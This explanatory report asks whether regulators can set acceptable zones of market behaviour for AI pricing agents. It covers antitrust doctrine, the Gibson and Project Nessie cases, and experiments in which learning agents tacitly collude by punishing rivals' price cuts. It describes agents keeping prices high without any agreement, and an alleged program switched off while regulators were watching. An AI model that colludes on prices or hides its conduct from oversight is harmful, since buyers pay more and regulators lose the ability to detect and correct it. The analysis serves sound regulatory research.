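# Can regulators specify acceptable regions of market behaviour for interacting AI agents?

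## What would it mean to permit a region of market behaviour?

A permitted region is a set of prices, bids, price patterns or software designs that a regulator declares acceptable in advance. Interest in the idea has grown because software now sets many prices, and two firms' programs can settle on high prices without anyone at either firm agreeing to anything. Competition law mostly bans agreements between rivals, so an authority that finds high prices and no agreement has little legal basis to act. With a permitted region, it could instead check whether the firms had stayed inside that region.

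Public worry about pricing software extends beyond collusion between rivals' software. Legislators in at least 30 US states considered pricing bills in 2026 (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*). Many shoppers fear that a shop will use their personal data to charge them more than other customers. That is a separate problem from collusion, which raises the price for everyone and needs no personal data.

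### What a pricing agent does

A pricing agent is software that sets prices or bids for a firm without a person approving each one. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists its typical inputs as prices, volumes, stock and how strongly customers react to price. The software forecasts demand, estimates how different prices would affect revenue or profit, often allowing for rivals' reactions, and applies the best price in near real time.

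Many of these tools are much simpler than that. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes the "repricers" that small sellers use on Amazon and similar sites, where the cheapest offer tends to win the "Buy Box" and be the one shoppers see first. The seller fills in a form with a starting price, a rule for when it holds the Buy Box (for example, keep the price or raise it by one), a rule for when it has lost it (match the rival or go one below), and what to do at the top and bottom of the allowed price range. The software then runs on its own. The researchers built a simplified form with nine possible prices for a laboratory experiment, and even that allows 67,068 different strategies.

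Other agents learn by trying prices, recording the profit, and shifting towards the prices that earned the most. Some firms now have a large language model set prices from an instruction in plain English. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) credits pricing software with lower costs, easier entry for new firms and prices that follow supply and demand more closely. A regulator that banned the software would give up these benefits.

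### Two sellers and four prices

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use a market small enough to work out by hand. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 0.1 for seller 1 to supply and 0.2 for seller 2. In each round, one buyer arrives with a valuation for each product, which is the most the buyer would pay for it. Each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product with the larger gap between valuation and price, but buys nothing if each product's price exceeds its valuation.

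A seller's expected profit in a round is its margin multiplied by its chance of a sale. A higher price raises the margin but lowers the chance of a sale. The seller's best response is the price that maximises its expected profit given what the rival charges. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.66. As long as seller 1 charges less than that, its chance of a sale is about 0.942 − p, where p is its own price. Its expected profit is then (p − 0.1)(0.942 − p), which peaks halfway between 0.1 and 0.942, at about 0.52.

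When each seller best-responds to the other, their prices settle at about 0.50 and 0.55. These are the competitive prices. They are a Nash equilibrium of the single round, because neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. They are far above cost because there are only two sellers and their products differ, so each can raise its price without losing all its customers.

If the two cooperate instead, their combined profit is highest at prices of about 0.60 and 0.66. These are also the monopoly prices, because a single owner of both products would choose them. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, and the monopoly pair is the most profitable case. Hartline and colleagues give the four prices, and the other figures below follow from their formula for demand.

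| Per round | Competitive prices | Collusive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1's price | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Seller 2's price | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Seller 1's profit | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| Seller 2's profit | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Buyers' surplus (valuation minus price paid) | 0.191 | 0.121 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 27.5% | 39.6% |

Both sellers gain, by about 6.5% between them. Buyers lose more than a third of their surplus, an amount nearly four times the sellers' gain. Part of that loss is money that moves to the sellers. The rest goes to no one, because about 12 buyers in every 100 would have bought at the competitive prices and now go without.

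The high prices would not hold in a single round, which economists call the stage game, because each seller would gain by undercutting the other. With seller 2 at 0.66, seller 1's best response is to cut its price from 0.60 to 0.52. This raises seller 1's profit from 0.171 to 0.177 and lowers seller 2's to 0.108, less than seller 2 would earn under competition. Similarly, with seller 1 at 0.60, seller 2's best response is to cut its price from 0.66 to 0.56.

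But sellers meet repeatedly, and they can keep prices high in two ways. One is express collusion, in which firms agree to do so. The CMA describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The other is tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other's behaviour. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.66 as long as seller 1 stays at 0.60, but returns permanently to 0.55 once seller 1 cuts its price. The cut earns seller 1 an extra 0.006 in the first round. In every later round, seller 1 earns 0.160 instead of 0.171, a loss of about 0.012, or twice the initial gain. Seller 1 therefore has good reason to keep its price at 0.60. The sellers have not communicated, and American courts do not treat such conduct as unlawful in itself.

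### Four things a regulator could limit

Suppose a regulator wants to keep these two sellers away from prices of 0.60 and 0.66. It could cap their prices at, say, 0.52 for seller 1 and 0.57 for seller 2. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a related approach, in which language-model sellers face a penalty based on expected damages when they price above the competitive benchmark. The penalty weighed most heavily during sustained high pricing and faded as prices fell. But whoever builds a simulation knows the benchmark, while a real regulator has to estimate it. If both sellers' costs rise by 0.1, the competitive prices rise to about 0.56 and 0.61, and sellers charging them would exceed the caps. If the true costs were about 0.26 and 0.38, then 0.60 and 0.66 would themselves be the competitive prices. To tell whether those prices reflect monopoly or competition,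 the regulator therefore needs cost figures from the sellers' own accounts.

A regulator could instead leave price levels alone and limit how often prices change, how far they jump, or how they respond to a rival's price. These limits would target the threat of retaliation that keeps prices high, but that threat is hard to identify. When seller 1 cuts its price to 0.52, seller 2 retaliates by cutting to 0.55, but a competitive seller would do the same, because 0.55 is its best response to 0.52. The suspicious price is the earlier 0.66. Limits on timing avoid this difficulty. If the sellers took turns setting prices and each had to hold a new price for ten rounds, seller 1 could profit from its undercut for several rounds before seller 2 could respond. This would weaken the threat but not remove it, since a patient seller would still take the later losses into account.

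Hartline and colleagues favour an approach that limits how much profit a seller forgoes, round by round, by charging something other than its best response, without setting any prices. They measure this with calibrated regret, the average profit a seller gave up by not replacing each price it used with a better one. At the competitive prices, the two sellers forgo nothing. At the collusive prices, seller 1 forgoes about 0.006 a round and seller 2 about 0.009. A firm that forgoes easy profit thousands of times in a row is probably getting something in return, most plausibly its rival's restraint.

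But firms also forgo profit because they are bad at pricing. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," the computer scientist Aaron Roth says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, adding that this has not historically been illegal. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, accepts that nobody can tell a seller who posts a high price to lead the market upwards from one who posts it out of ignorance. He counts both as uncompetitive, and argues that it is fair to require sellers to meet his test because standard learning algorithms meet it easily. That seems reasonable for a firm that already buys pricing software, but it is a lot to ask of a shopkeeper who prices goods by hand.

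Lastly, a regulator could limit how the software works and what data it may use. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) proposes that the law prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, and that authorities look for those properties by examining the code or running the program on test data. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change their prices at different moments, collusive outcomes depend heavily on what information the programs use. In the two-seller market, a regulator could prevent direct retaliation by forbidding seller 2's agent to read seller 1's price. However, the agent could still observe its own sales. Seller 1's cut to 0.52 lowers seller 2's chance of a sale from about 26% to 23%, a difference the agent could detect over enough rounds. The options that software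 vendors offer also matter. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, average prices were highest where the dashboard supplied a ready-made rule for responding to a rival in kind.

### How a region differs from a price cap and from a ban on agreements

A price cap is the closest familiar rule to a permitted region, and a region that limits price levels can look just like one. But their aims differ. A permitted region uses competition as its standard and need not include a price. A cap may push prices below what competition would produce. For example, a cap of 0.40 on both sellers would please buyers but would not show whether the sellers were competing.

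Charging more than a cap breaks the rule, but with a region the regulator also has to decide the legal effect of going outside it. It can make the region a safe harbour, so that conduct inside cannot be punished and conduct outside can be challenged but is not automatically illegal. It can instead forbid everything outside, or treat a step outside as grounds for an investigation. If the limit for seller 1 is 0.52, a price of 0.53 could therefore lead to a loss of immunity, a fine or an investigation. Under a safe harbour, two sellers could also meet, agree on prices of 0.52 and 0.57, and claim protection, so the regulator would have to write the rule to protect pricing decisions but never agreements.

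A ban on agreements instead regulates how sellers arrive at their prices. Charging 0.60 and 0.66 is illegal if the sellers agreed on those prices, but generally legal in the United States if each seller's program arrived at them independently. Judges have stopped there for a practical reason. In a 1988 opinion that Hartline, Long and Zhang quote, Judge Breyer granted that such parallel pricing is undesirable but doubted that a court could frame a remedy, since no one can sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. Specifying a permitted region is an attempt to write an order that a firm could follow.

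### What a workable region needs

The regulator must be able to measure whether a firm is inside the permitted region. Prices are usually easy to see, but costs are not, and neither is the number of units a seller would have sold at a price it never charged. A test of best response depends on that number. Hartline would have regulators rely on observable data rather than inspect source code, partly to protect trade secrets.

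A firm must also be able to comply whatever its rivals do. Suppose a rule says that the average price in the market may not exceed 0.53. If seller 2 keeps its price at 0.66, seller 1 would have to drop to 0.40, well below any price that makes sense for it. Under a rule about best responses, seller 1 could comply by charging 0.52. Hartline insists that firms be able to comply regardless of their rivals because, in his view, collusion requires at least two firms and each must have some way to stay out of it.

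A rule should let honest firms pass at modest cost. A carelessly written rule can easily fail them, for instance by treating prices that rise and fall together as a sign of wrongdoing. Hartline, Long and Zhang give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more during the week because they all know demand is higher then.

Colluding firms should fail the audit, and uncertainty about costs is most harmful to this requirement. If a regulator widens the limits so that a seller whose costs may have risen can pass, a seller that only behaves as if its costs had risen can pass too. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found this in simulations. Learning programs that had reached supracompetitive prices failed the audit when the regulator knew their costs closely, but passed when it allowed for costs far above the true ones. In the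 two-seller market, a regulator must accept the full monopoly prices if it cannot rule out costs of 0.26 and 0.38.

A badly drawn region can help sellers collude, which is worse than failing to catch them. If the regulator publishes 0.60 and 0.66 as the upper limits, it gives both sellers prices to coordinate on. If it forbids sudden price cuts to keep prices stable, it outlaws seller 1's drop from 0.60 to 0.52, which would have ended the high prices.

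## Why does price-fixing law miss agents that never agree?

In an American civil case, price-fixing law misses two independent pricing agents because they have made no agreement, not because software lacks intentions, as many commentators suppose. Firms can openly aim to keep prices high by following one another without breaking the law, as long as they never agree to do so. Firms that do agree are liable even if they meant well. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against trial lawyers who had jointly held out for higher fees, however altruistic their motives may have been. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, concludes from such cases that intent matters only as evidence of how a practice will affect competition.

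### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price-fixing, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has confined the ban to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate firms acted together and that this harmed competition without a good enough reason. If competitors agreed to fix prices, courts presume the harm, so proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation. For most other arrangements, they apply a "rule of reason" and weigh the harm against the benefits. If two agents arrive at 0.60 and 0.66 independently, their firms have not acted together, so courts never weigh the harm, however much the buyers lose.

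Courts describe an agreement as a meeting of minds, or a conscious commitment to a common scheme, which need not be written down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court repeated an old formula that an agreement may be "tacit or express". Tacit collusion, in which firms only watch each other's prices and respond, does not count as a tacit agreement. Firms must do something more. Sethi gives the example of *United States v. Foley* (1979), in which Washington estate agents met for a private dinner. The host announced that he would raise his commission from 6% to 7% and did not care what the others did. Several of them followed. Nobody had promised anything, but the announcement, which had gone only to competitors and was of no use to customers, counted as evidence of a conspiracy.

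Article 101 of the EU treaty bans price-fixing by agreement or by "concerted practice", in which firms make some kind of contact and knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, without agreeing on a plan. In the *Eturas* case (2016), an online booking platform sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts and built the cap into its software. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be liable although they had not discussed it with one another, but their liability still depended on the message. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, found no case in which an EU or national authority had punished firms because their self-learning agents had coordinated by themselves, and doubts that Article 101 as courts now read it would cover one.

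### From parallel prices to an agreement

Colluding firms seldom leave a signed contract, so courts let plaintiffs prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs usually start with parallel behaviour, but that alone is not enough. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors refused to let a suburban cinema show new releases. Each would have refused regardless of what the others did, because downtown cinemas drew more customers.

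In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court recognised that tacit collusion, or conscious parallelism, can let a few large firms in effect share monopoly power, but described it as "not in itself unlawful". In *Twombly*, the Court applied this rule at the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, and the Court dismissed the claim because the companies' parallel conduct fitted ordinary business strategy just as well as conspiracy. A plaintiff who has only evidence of parallel prices will therefore usually lose before getting access to the defendants' files, which now include the code of their pricing agents.

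The additional kinds of evidence that courts look for are called "plus factors". Examples are an invitation to collude, talks between competitors, an exchange of private data, or a price rise that would make sense for a firm only if its rivals matched it. Evidence about the market itself helps much less, because having few sellers, similar products and visible prices makes both agreements easier to keep and tacit collusion easier. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow calls this the paradox of proof. Firms that can coordinate tacitly have the least need to risk a meeting, so the markets where prices are most likely to be too high are also those where a secret agreement is hardest to infer.

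### Why judges leave tacit collusion alone

The law tolerates parallel prices partly because prices are weak evidence of collusion. As in the two-seller market, the same prices can reflect monopoly or competition, depending on the sellers' costs. If courts punished parallel prices, they would also punish sellers who all raised their prices because the same raw material became more expensive.

Even if a court could be certain, it would still have to order a remedy. In *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Judge Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". The fewer sellers a market has, the less a firm can ignore its rivals' reactions, and any sensible manager takes them into account. If a firm doubles its sales in a market with a hundred equal sellers, it takes about 1% of each rival's sales, and they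 may hardly notice. In a market with three equal sellers, it takes half of each rival's sales, and they will certainly respond.

A court could instead forbid sellers to publish their prices, but customers need to see them too. When drivers on Martha's Vineyard sued the island's petrol stations, the stations asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices, and the court agreed that this would be absurd. Or a court could set prices itself, but the Supreme Court has said that judges are badly suited to doing so.

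A court could also order each seller to charge its best response to its rivals' current prices. That order is easy to state, but to enforce it the court would need to know each seller's costs and demand, and check them again whenever either changed.

Scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether this difficulty justifies leaving tacit collusion lawful. Donald Turner, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, thought it did. He argued that a seller in a concentrated market behaves like any other rational seller, with one more fact to consider, so a ban would amount to ordering it to behave irrationally. Richard Posner disagreed in 1969. He compared a seller who raises its price to someone who advertises a reward for a lost dog. The advertisement is an offer, and whoever returns the dog accepts it without saying a word. Similarly, a seller offers to stop competing by raising its price, and its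 rivals accept by raising theirs. Posner thought that firms choose to do this and that penalties could deter them.

Turner did not really dispute the comparison. He accepted that the word "agreement" could stretch that far, but objected to the consequences. Posner later became a judge and applied the narrower rule. In *In re Text Messaging* (2015), a suit over the price of text messages, he wrote that competitors in concentrated markets "watch each other like hawks", and ruled for the mobile carriers because following a leader's price is not an agreement. An earlier opinion in the same litigation had explained that the Sherman Act forbids sellers to agree not to compete but does not require them to compete.

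Kaplow would judge the conduct by its economic effect. If firms keep prices above the competitive level by responding to one another, he sees little reason to care whether they talked first, since buyers pay the same either way. He thinks the law should use fines to push firms to act as though each round of pricing were the only one. This partly answers Breyer, because a fine for past conduct does not require a judge to dictate future prices. But a firm that wants to avoid the fine has to know which prices will attract it, so someone still has to define the limit of competitive pricing.

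### Hotels that bought the same software

*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, was the first case about pricing software to reach an American appeal court. Hotel guests claimed that several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had overcharged them by using programs from the same vendor, Cendyn. The main program, GuestRev, combines a hotel's own bookings and prices with rivals' public prices and recommends room rates at least once a day. A hotel can let the program set rates automatically, and Cendyn advertised that its customers accepted 90% of the recommendations. The hotels signed up one by one over about a decade, beginning with Caesars in 2004.

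The guests' first claim was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke because competitors coordinate through a common supplier. The trial court found too little evidence of such an agreement, and on appeal the guests dropped this claim and kept only their second, that the separate software licences had together pushed up prices.

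The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim against Cendyn in August 2025. Under each licence, the hotel paid for Cendyn's software but remained free to set any price it liked. The judges also thought that taking advice from the same firm does not remove a hotel's reason to undercut its rivals. They compared Cendyn to a market researcher who tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late, so that each hotel can charge extra for a late checkout.

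The comparison is weak because a market researcher describes the guests, whereas GuestRev recommends a price to each of several competing hotels. Sethi points out that such a vendor has a conflict of interest, because if its advice starts a price war between two customers, both earn less and have less reason to renew. But the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data, and they had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed to follow its advice, so the court had little left to condemn.

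*Gibson* is therefore narrower than its reputation. The judges noted that their analysis might change if a vendor shared one hotel's confidential data with another. They did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control of its prices, and they said that the freedom to reject recommendations would not protect hotels that had agreed to accept them. The full court declined to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court refused to take the case in April 2026, though such a refusal is not an endorsement of the ruling.

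Three months later, guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City won an appeal over software from the same vendor. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the Third Circuit held that they had plausibly alleged a price-fixing agreement among the hotels, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026). Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) calls this arguably a split between the two courts. The conflict looks smaller because the Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim on which the Atlantic City guests won. In both cases the guests accused people of coordinating through shared software, so neither court had to consider what happens when each firm runs its own agent and the agents coordinate by themselves.

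### Amazon's Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, has come closer to that question in its suit against Amazon. According to Sethi's summary, the FTC alleges that an Amazon program called Project Nessie predicted whether the online shop with the lowest price for a product would raise its price too if Amazon did. Where that was likely, Amazon charged more, and if the rival didn't follow, the program reversed the increase. The FTC says this earned Amazon over $1 billion in profit between 2016 and 2018.

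The two-seller market shows why such a program depends on how its rival responds. Suppose the sellers start at the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55, where seller 1 earns 0.160 a round, and seller 1 raises its price to 0.60. If seller 2 keeps its price at 0.55, seller 1's profit falls to 0.150. If seller 2 makes its best response, 0.56, seller 1 still earns only 0.152. But if seller 2 raises its price to 0.66, seller 1 earns 0.171. Seller 1 gains only when seller 2 passes up an easy chance to undercut it, and a program that can predict when this will happen avoids most of the failed attempts. Seller 2 might simply be following a rule that keeps its price 10% above seller 1's.

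The FTC could not easily call this an agreement, so it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and reaches some conduct by a single firm. In September 2024 the trial judge refused to dismiss the claim against Amazon. An appeal court had held in 1984, in a case about petrol additives, that when firms have no agreement, Section 5 requires some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose. The judge relied on the FTC's allegations that Amazon had such a purpose.

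The FTC alleges that people at Amazon built the program to raise rivals' prices and turned it off when regulators were paying close attention. Allegations this helpful to a case are unusual. If an agent had arrived at the same strategy by trial and error, there might be no design document to show a judge and no manager who knew about it. Section 5 doesn't require an agreement, but on this reading it requires evidence that may not exist when an agent learns the strategy itself.

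### Collective dominance in the European Union

EU law can also reach firms that have no agreement. Article 102 of the treaty forbids firms from abusing a dominant position, and several firms can hold one together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted in September, confirm that this "collective dominance" can arise from tacit coordination alone. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding, observe whether the others keep to it, and expect a response if they depart from it. Outside competitors and customers must also be too weak to disrupt the coordination.

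The Commission expects algorithms to make several of these conditions easier to meet. Tacit coordination is usually harder among firms that differ in size and costs, but software from a platform or an outside vendor may help them coordinate. AI may also let firms monitor each other's behaviour in markets that used to be opaque. The Commission says in a footnote that growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. It also admits that authorities have only rarely applied Article 102 to tacit coordination.

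The two sellers at 0.60 and 0.66 would probably qualify. They are the only sellers, each can see the other's price, and each knows that a price cut would bring back competition. The European Commission treats a return to normal competition as a possible deterrent and does not require proof that anyone has threatened or punished a rival.

But dominance is lawful in itself, so an authority must also prove an abuse. The guidelines deal only with abuses that exclude competitors, such as selling below cost to drive a rival out, and two sellers who simply keep prices high exclude nobody. The Commission says its account of dominance also applies to other abuses, including excessive prices, but it does not set out how to prove them. Article 102 requires neither an agreement nor intent, since abuse is an objective concept. The collusive prices in the example are 20% above the competitive ones, but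 to argue that this is excessive, an authority would still have to estimate the competitive prices, as it would to draw a permitted region around price levels.

### Does software remove the old excuses?

Sethi argues that existing American law can deal with collusion by software. In Sethi's view, courts tolerate tacit collusion only because they cannot prove it reliably or stop it without doing more harm than good, and neither reason applies to software. Experts can read or test a program, as in Harrington's 2018 proposal, to see whether it punishes price cuts. A court can then order the firm to remove the collusive feature, while prices stay public and the firm remains free to use other software. Sethi treats using a program with such a feature as the extra step that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement, much as the dinner announcement did in *Foley*.

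The part of this argument about remedies works well for programs like Nessie. The FTC says that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. If so, a judge could order Amazon to leave it off without setting any prices, which makes Breyer's objection much weaker.

It works less well for agents that learn, because a firm that deletes one collusive agent may train another that behaves the same way. Sethi suggests keeping rivals' past prices out of the agent's memory, while still letting it respond to current or recent ones. But agents can collude using only recent prices. Seller 2 can carry out the threat that keeps seller 1 at 0.60 by remembering only whether the last round's prices were the collusive ones.

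Collusion is also harder to prove than Sethi suggests. Sethi proposes that experts look for rules that tie a firm's price to a rival's, and gives as an unambiguous example a program that always charges 99.8% of the rival's price. But a shop that promises to be slightly cheaper than the one across the road might use the same rule. A competitive seller also responds to its rival's price, because its best response depends on it. Sethi says that such dependence contradicts competitive equilibrium, where firms take the market price as given, but that describes a market with very many sellers, where few people worry about tacit collusion. With two sellers, an expert has to establish whether the program responds by more or less than the best response would, which requires knowing costs and demand as well as the code.

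A private plaintiff would also have trouble obtaining the code. After *Twombly*, a court will not usually make the defendant hand over its files until the plaintiff has pointed to something beyond parallel prices, and when each firm runs its own agent, prices may be all that an outsider can see. An authority that can demand records before it sues is more likely than customers to be able to use Sethi's tests.

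The word "agreement" is also an obstacle. In opinions of 2004 and 2010, the Third Circuit gave two grounds for leaving conscious parallelism alone: courts cannot remedy it, and it is not an agreement within the meaning of the Sherman Act. Better evidence and better remedies address only the first ground. The law professor Michal Gal adds that if software merely does what people may lawfully do, calling it an agreement treats software and people differently without good reason. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC, suggested in 2017 replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" and asking whether what Bob does is legal.

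Sethi answers that nobody can inspect Bob's mind or order him to forget what he knows about his rivals, but a program can be examined and changed. The article also cites a line of Supreme Court cases that put economic substance above legal form. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), for instance, the Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, even if their managers agree on a price, because they were never independent competitors.

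That case shows that the law may not require a formal agreement, but it does not show that firms can agree without any contact. In *Foley* the host spoke to his competitors. In another of Sethi's examples, from the early 1990s, airlines posted planned fare increases days ahead in a shared database, using codes that rivals could read and passengers could not. In both cases, firms sent messages by means other than the prices customers paid. Two firms that train their agents separately may not have sent any such message. Sethi is right that a company should answer for its software as it does for its staff, but that only makes the software's act the company's own and does not show that the other firm agreed to it.

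Courts could take the step anyway, and Turner and Posner both thought the statute's wording allowed it. But a firm that breaks Section 1 can owe its customers three times their losses, and judges may hesitate to impose that on a firm whose managers neither spoke to a rival nor knew what their agent had learned. A legislature or regulator can avoid this problem by banning the conduct directly. Harrington proposes to do this by outlawing pricing programs with listed properties. Some recent state laws take the same approach, as does the Justice Department's 2025 settlement with RealPage, a rent-software company, though the settlement covers only that vendor. Such rules do not depend on finding an agreement, but they must describe in advance what a firm's software may not do.

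## How do pricing agents arrive at high prices in experiments?

In experiments, pricing agents have kept prices high in several ways. Some learn to punish a rival that cuts its price. Others underestimate what a lower price would earn, or run on settings that favour high prices. Agents built on language models often just start with high prices and stop adjusting them. Rules for pricing software have to fit the way it keeps prices high, because a limit that works against one of these behaviours can have no effect on another.

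Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated markets, where the researcher knows the competitive and monopoly prices.

### Agents that learn to punish a price cut

Most of this research goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two simulated firms used the same kind of agent, a Q-learner, to set prices simultaneously, round after round. The agents could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance.

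A Q-learner keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last round, and each column for a price the agent could charge now. The cell where they meet holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After each round the agent updates a single cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

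new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much one round can change the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much the next round's profit counts relative to this round's. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate in its row, but sometimes it picks a price at random so that it learns about cells it would otherwise never visit. Calvano and colleagues made these random choices frequent at first and gradually phased them out.

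The last term of the formula lets the agent's table of estimates reflect the threat of retaliation. In the two-seller market, suppose δ is 0.95 and seller 2 again answers any undercut by returning to 0.55 permanently. Seller 1's estimate for staying at 0.60 approaches 0.171 / (1 − 0.95), or about 3.4. Its estimate for cutting to 0.52 approaches about 3.2, because it would earn 0.177 for one round and 0.160 in every round after that. The agent keeps its price at 0.60 because that estimate is higher, although nobody has programmed it to avoid retaliation.

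To compare markets, the researchers used an index called the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

π is the firms' average profit once the agents have settled, πᴺ is the profit at competitive prices and πᴹ is the profit at monopoly prices. The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The two sellers in the example together earn 0.274 at competitive prices and 0.291 at collusive prices, so a profit gain of 0.85 would mean a joint profit of about 0.289.

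Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but seldom reached the monopoly level. With three or four firms, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

High prices might only mean that the agents are bad at pricing, so the researchers checked whether the agents could have earned more. In the main setting, about half the sessions ended with each agent playing a best response to the other's whole strategy, and the average agent missed only 0.2% of its possible profit. The researchers also lowered the discount factor δ so that the agents valued future profit less, since a threat of later punishment cannot deter an agent that ignores the future. At a δ of 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 0.80 to 0.16, and the coarse list of prices could account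 for about 0.12 of that 0.16. The gain rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which the researchers attributed to a side effect on the speed of learning.

A more direct check is to force a price cut after the agents have settled. The researcher makes one agent charge less, then lets both carry on from their tables. Calvano and colleagues found that prices stayed low for a limited time and then gradually returned to their high level. The return matters more than the cut because a competitive seller might also cut its price.

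*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos) compares how trained agents and agents that had learned almost nothing reacted to forced price cuts. A program sorted the resulting price paths by shape. When both agents always updated their prices at the same time, the trained agents' paths formed a distinct group. But the paper also cites Epivent and Lambin, who found that Q-learners "punish" price rises as well as price cuts, even when they have settled below the competitive price. Some of what looks like punishment may therefore be an agent returning to a familiar price.

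A limit on price levels would have caught these agents, provided the regulator knew the competitive price. In this market each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. A limit on reactions would have been hard to apply if the regulator saw only market data. In 64% of sessions in the main setting both agents ended up holding their prices constant, and a punishment shows only after an agent cuts its price. The regulator would have to run the forced-cut test on the agents themselves. A limit on inputs that left agents unable to remember any prices would prevent punishment, but agents without a memory can also end up at high prices.

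### Agents that misjudge a lower price

In a simplified version of the same two-seller market, each agent can charge only its competitive (low) price or its collusive (high) price. If seller 2 charges the high price, seller 1 earns 0.177 a round by charging the low price and 0.171 by charging the high one. If seller 2 charges the low price, seller 1 earns 0.160 by charging the low price and 0.150 by charging the high one. Seller 1 therefore earns more with the low price whatever seller 2 does. Neither agent remembers past prices. Each agent keeps a running estimate of what each of its two prices earns, and updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged.

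Suppose both sellers start at the high price. Eventually one tries the low price at random, earns more and switches. That lowers its rival's profit, so the rival switches too. With both at the low price, seller 1's estimate for that price falls from 0.177 towards 0.160. Its estimate for the high price stays at, say, 0.165, because it no longer charges that price. Once the low-price estimate drops below 0.165, seller 1 returns to the high price. If seller 2 does so at the same time, both earn the collusive profit again and the high price looks justified to them.

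If seller 2 stays at the low price instead, seller 1 earns 0.150 and soon stops charging the high price. Neither agent threatens the other. Seller 1 underestimates the profit from the low price because it learned that figure while seller 2 was also charging a low price. Against a rival charging 0.66, the low price would earn 0.177.

Banchio and Skrzypacz, and separately Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, observed this pattern before Banchio and Mantegazza explained how the agents' behaviour becomes synchronised. The pattern depends on agents that experiment little and learn only about the price they charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether an agent also learns what its other prices would have earned.

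Economists call high prices "genuine" collusion when punishment sustains them and "spurious" collusion when the agents merely fail to find a profitable price cut, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains. The paper also shows that Q-learners can keep prices high permanently once they stop experimenting. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker and co-authors that the outcome depends on how agents experiment. Agents that experiment at random still learn genuinely collusive strategies, even when they update their estimate only for the price they charged.

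The agents in the example have to return to the high price together, which is unlikely unless they reprice at the same time. Conjeaud and co-authors tested this with memoryless Q-learners and 20 possible prices. Agents that repriced together could sustain high prices, but agents that repriced at independent random times ended up close to the competitive outcome. In a two-price version, the researchers had two agents reprice together for 100,000 updates, then changed the timing so that they were no longer synchronized. The agents failed to return to high prices together and charged the low price most of the time.

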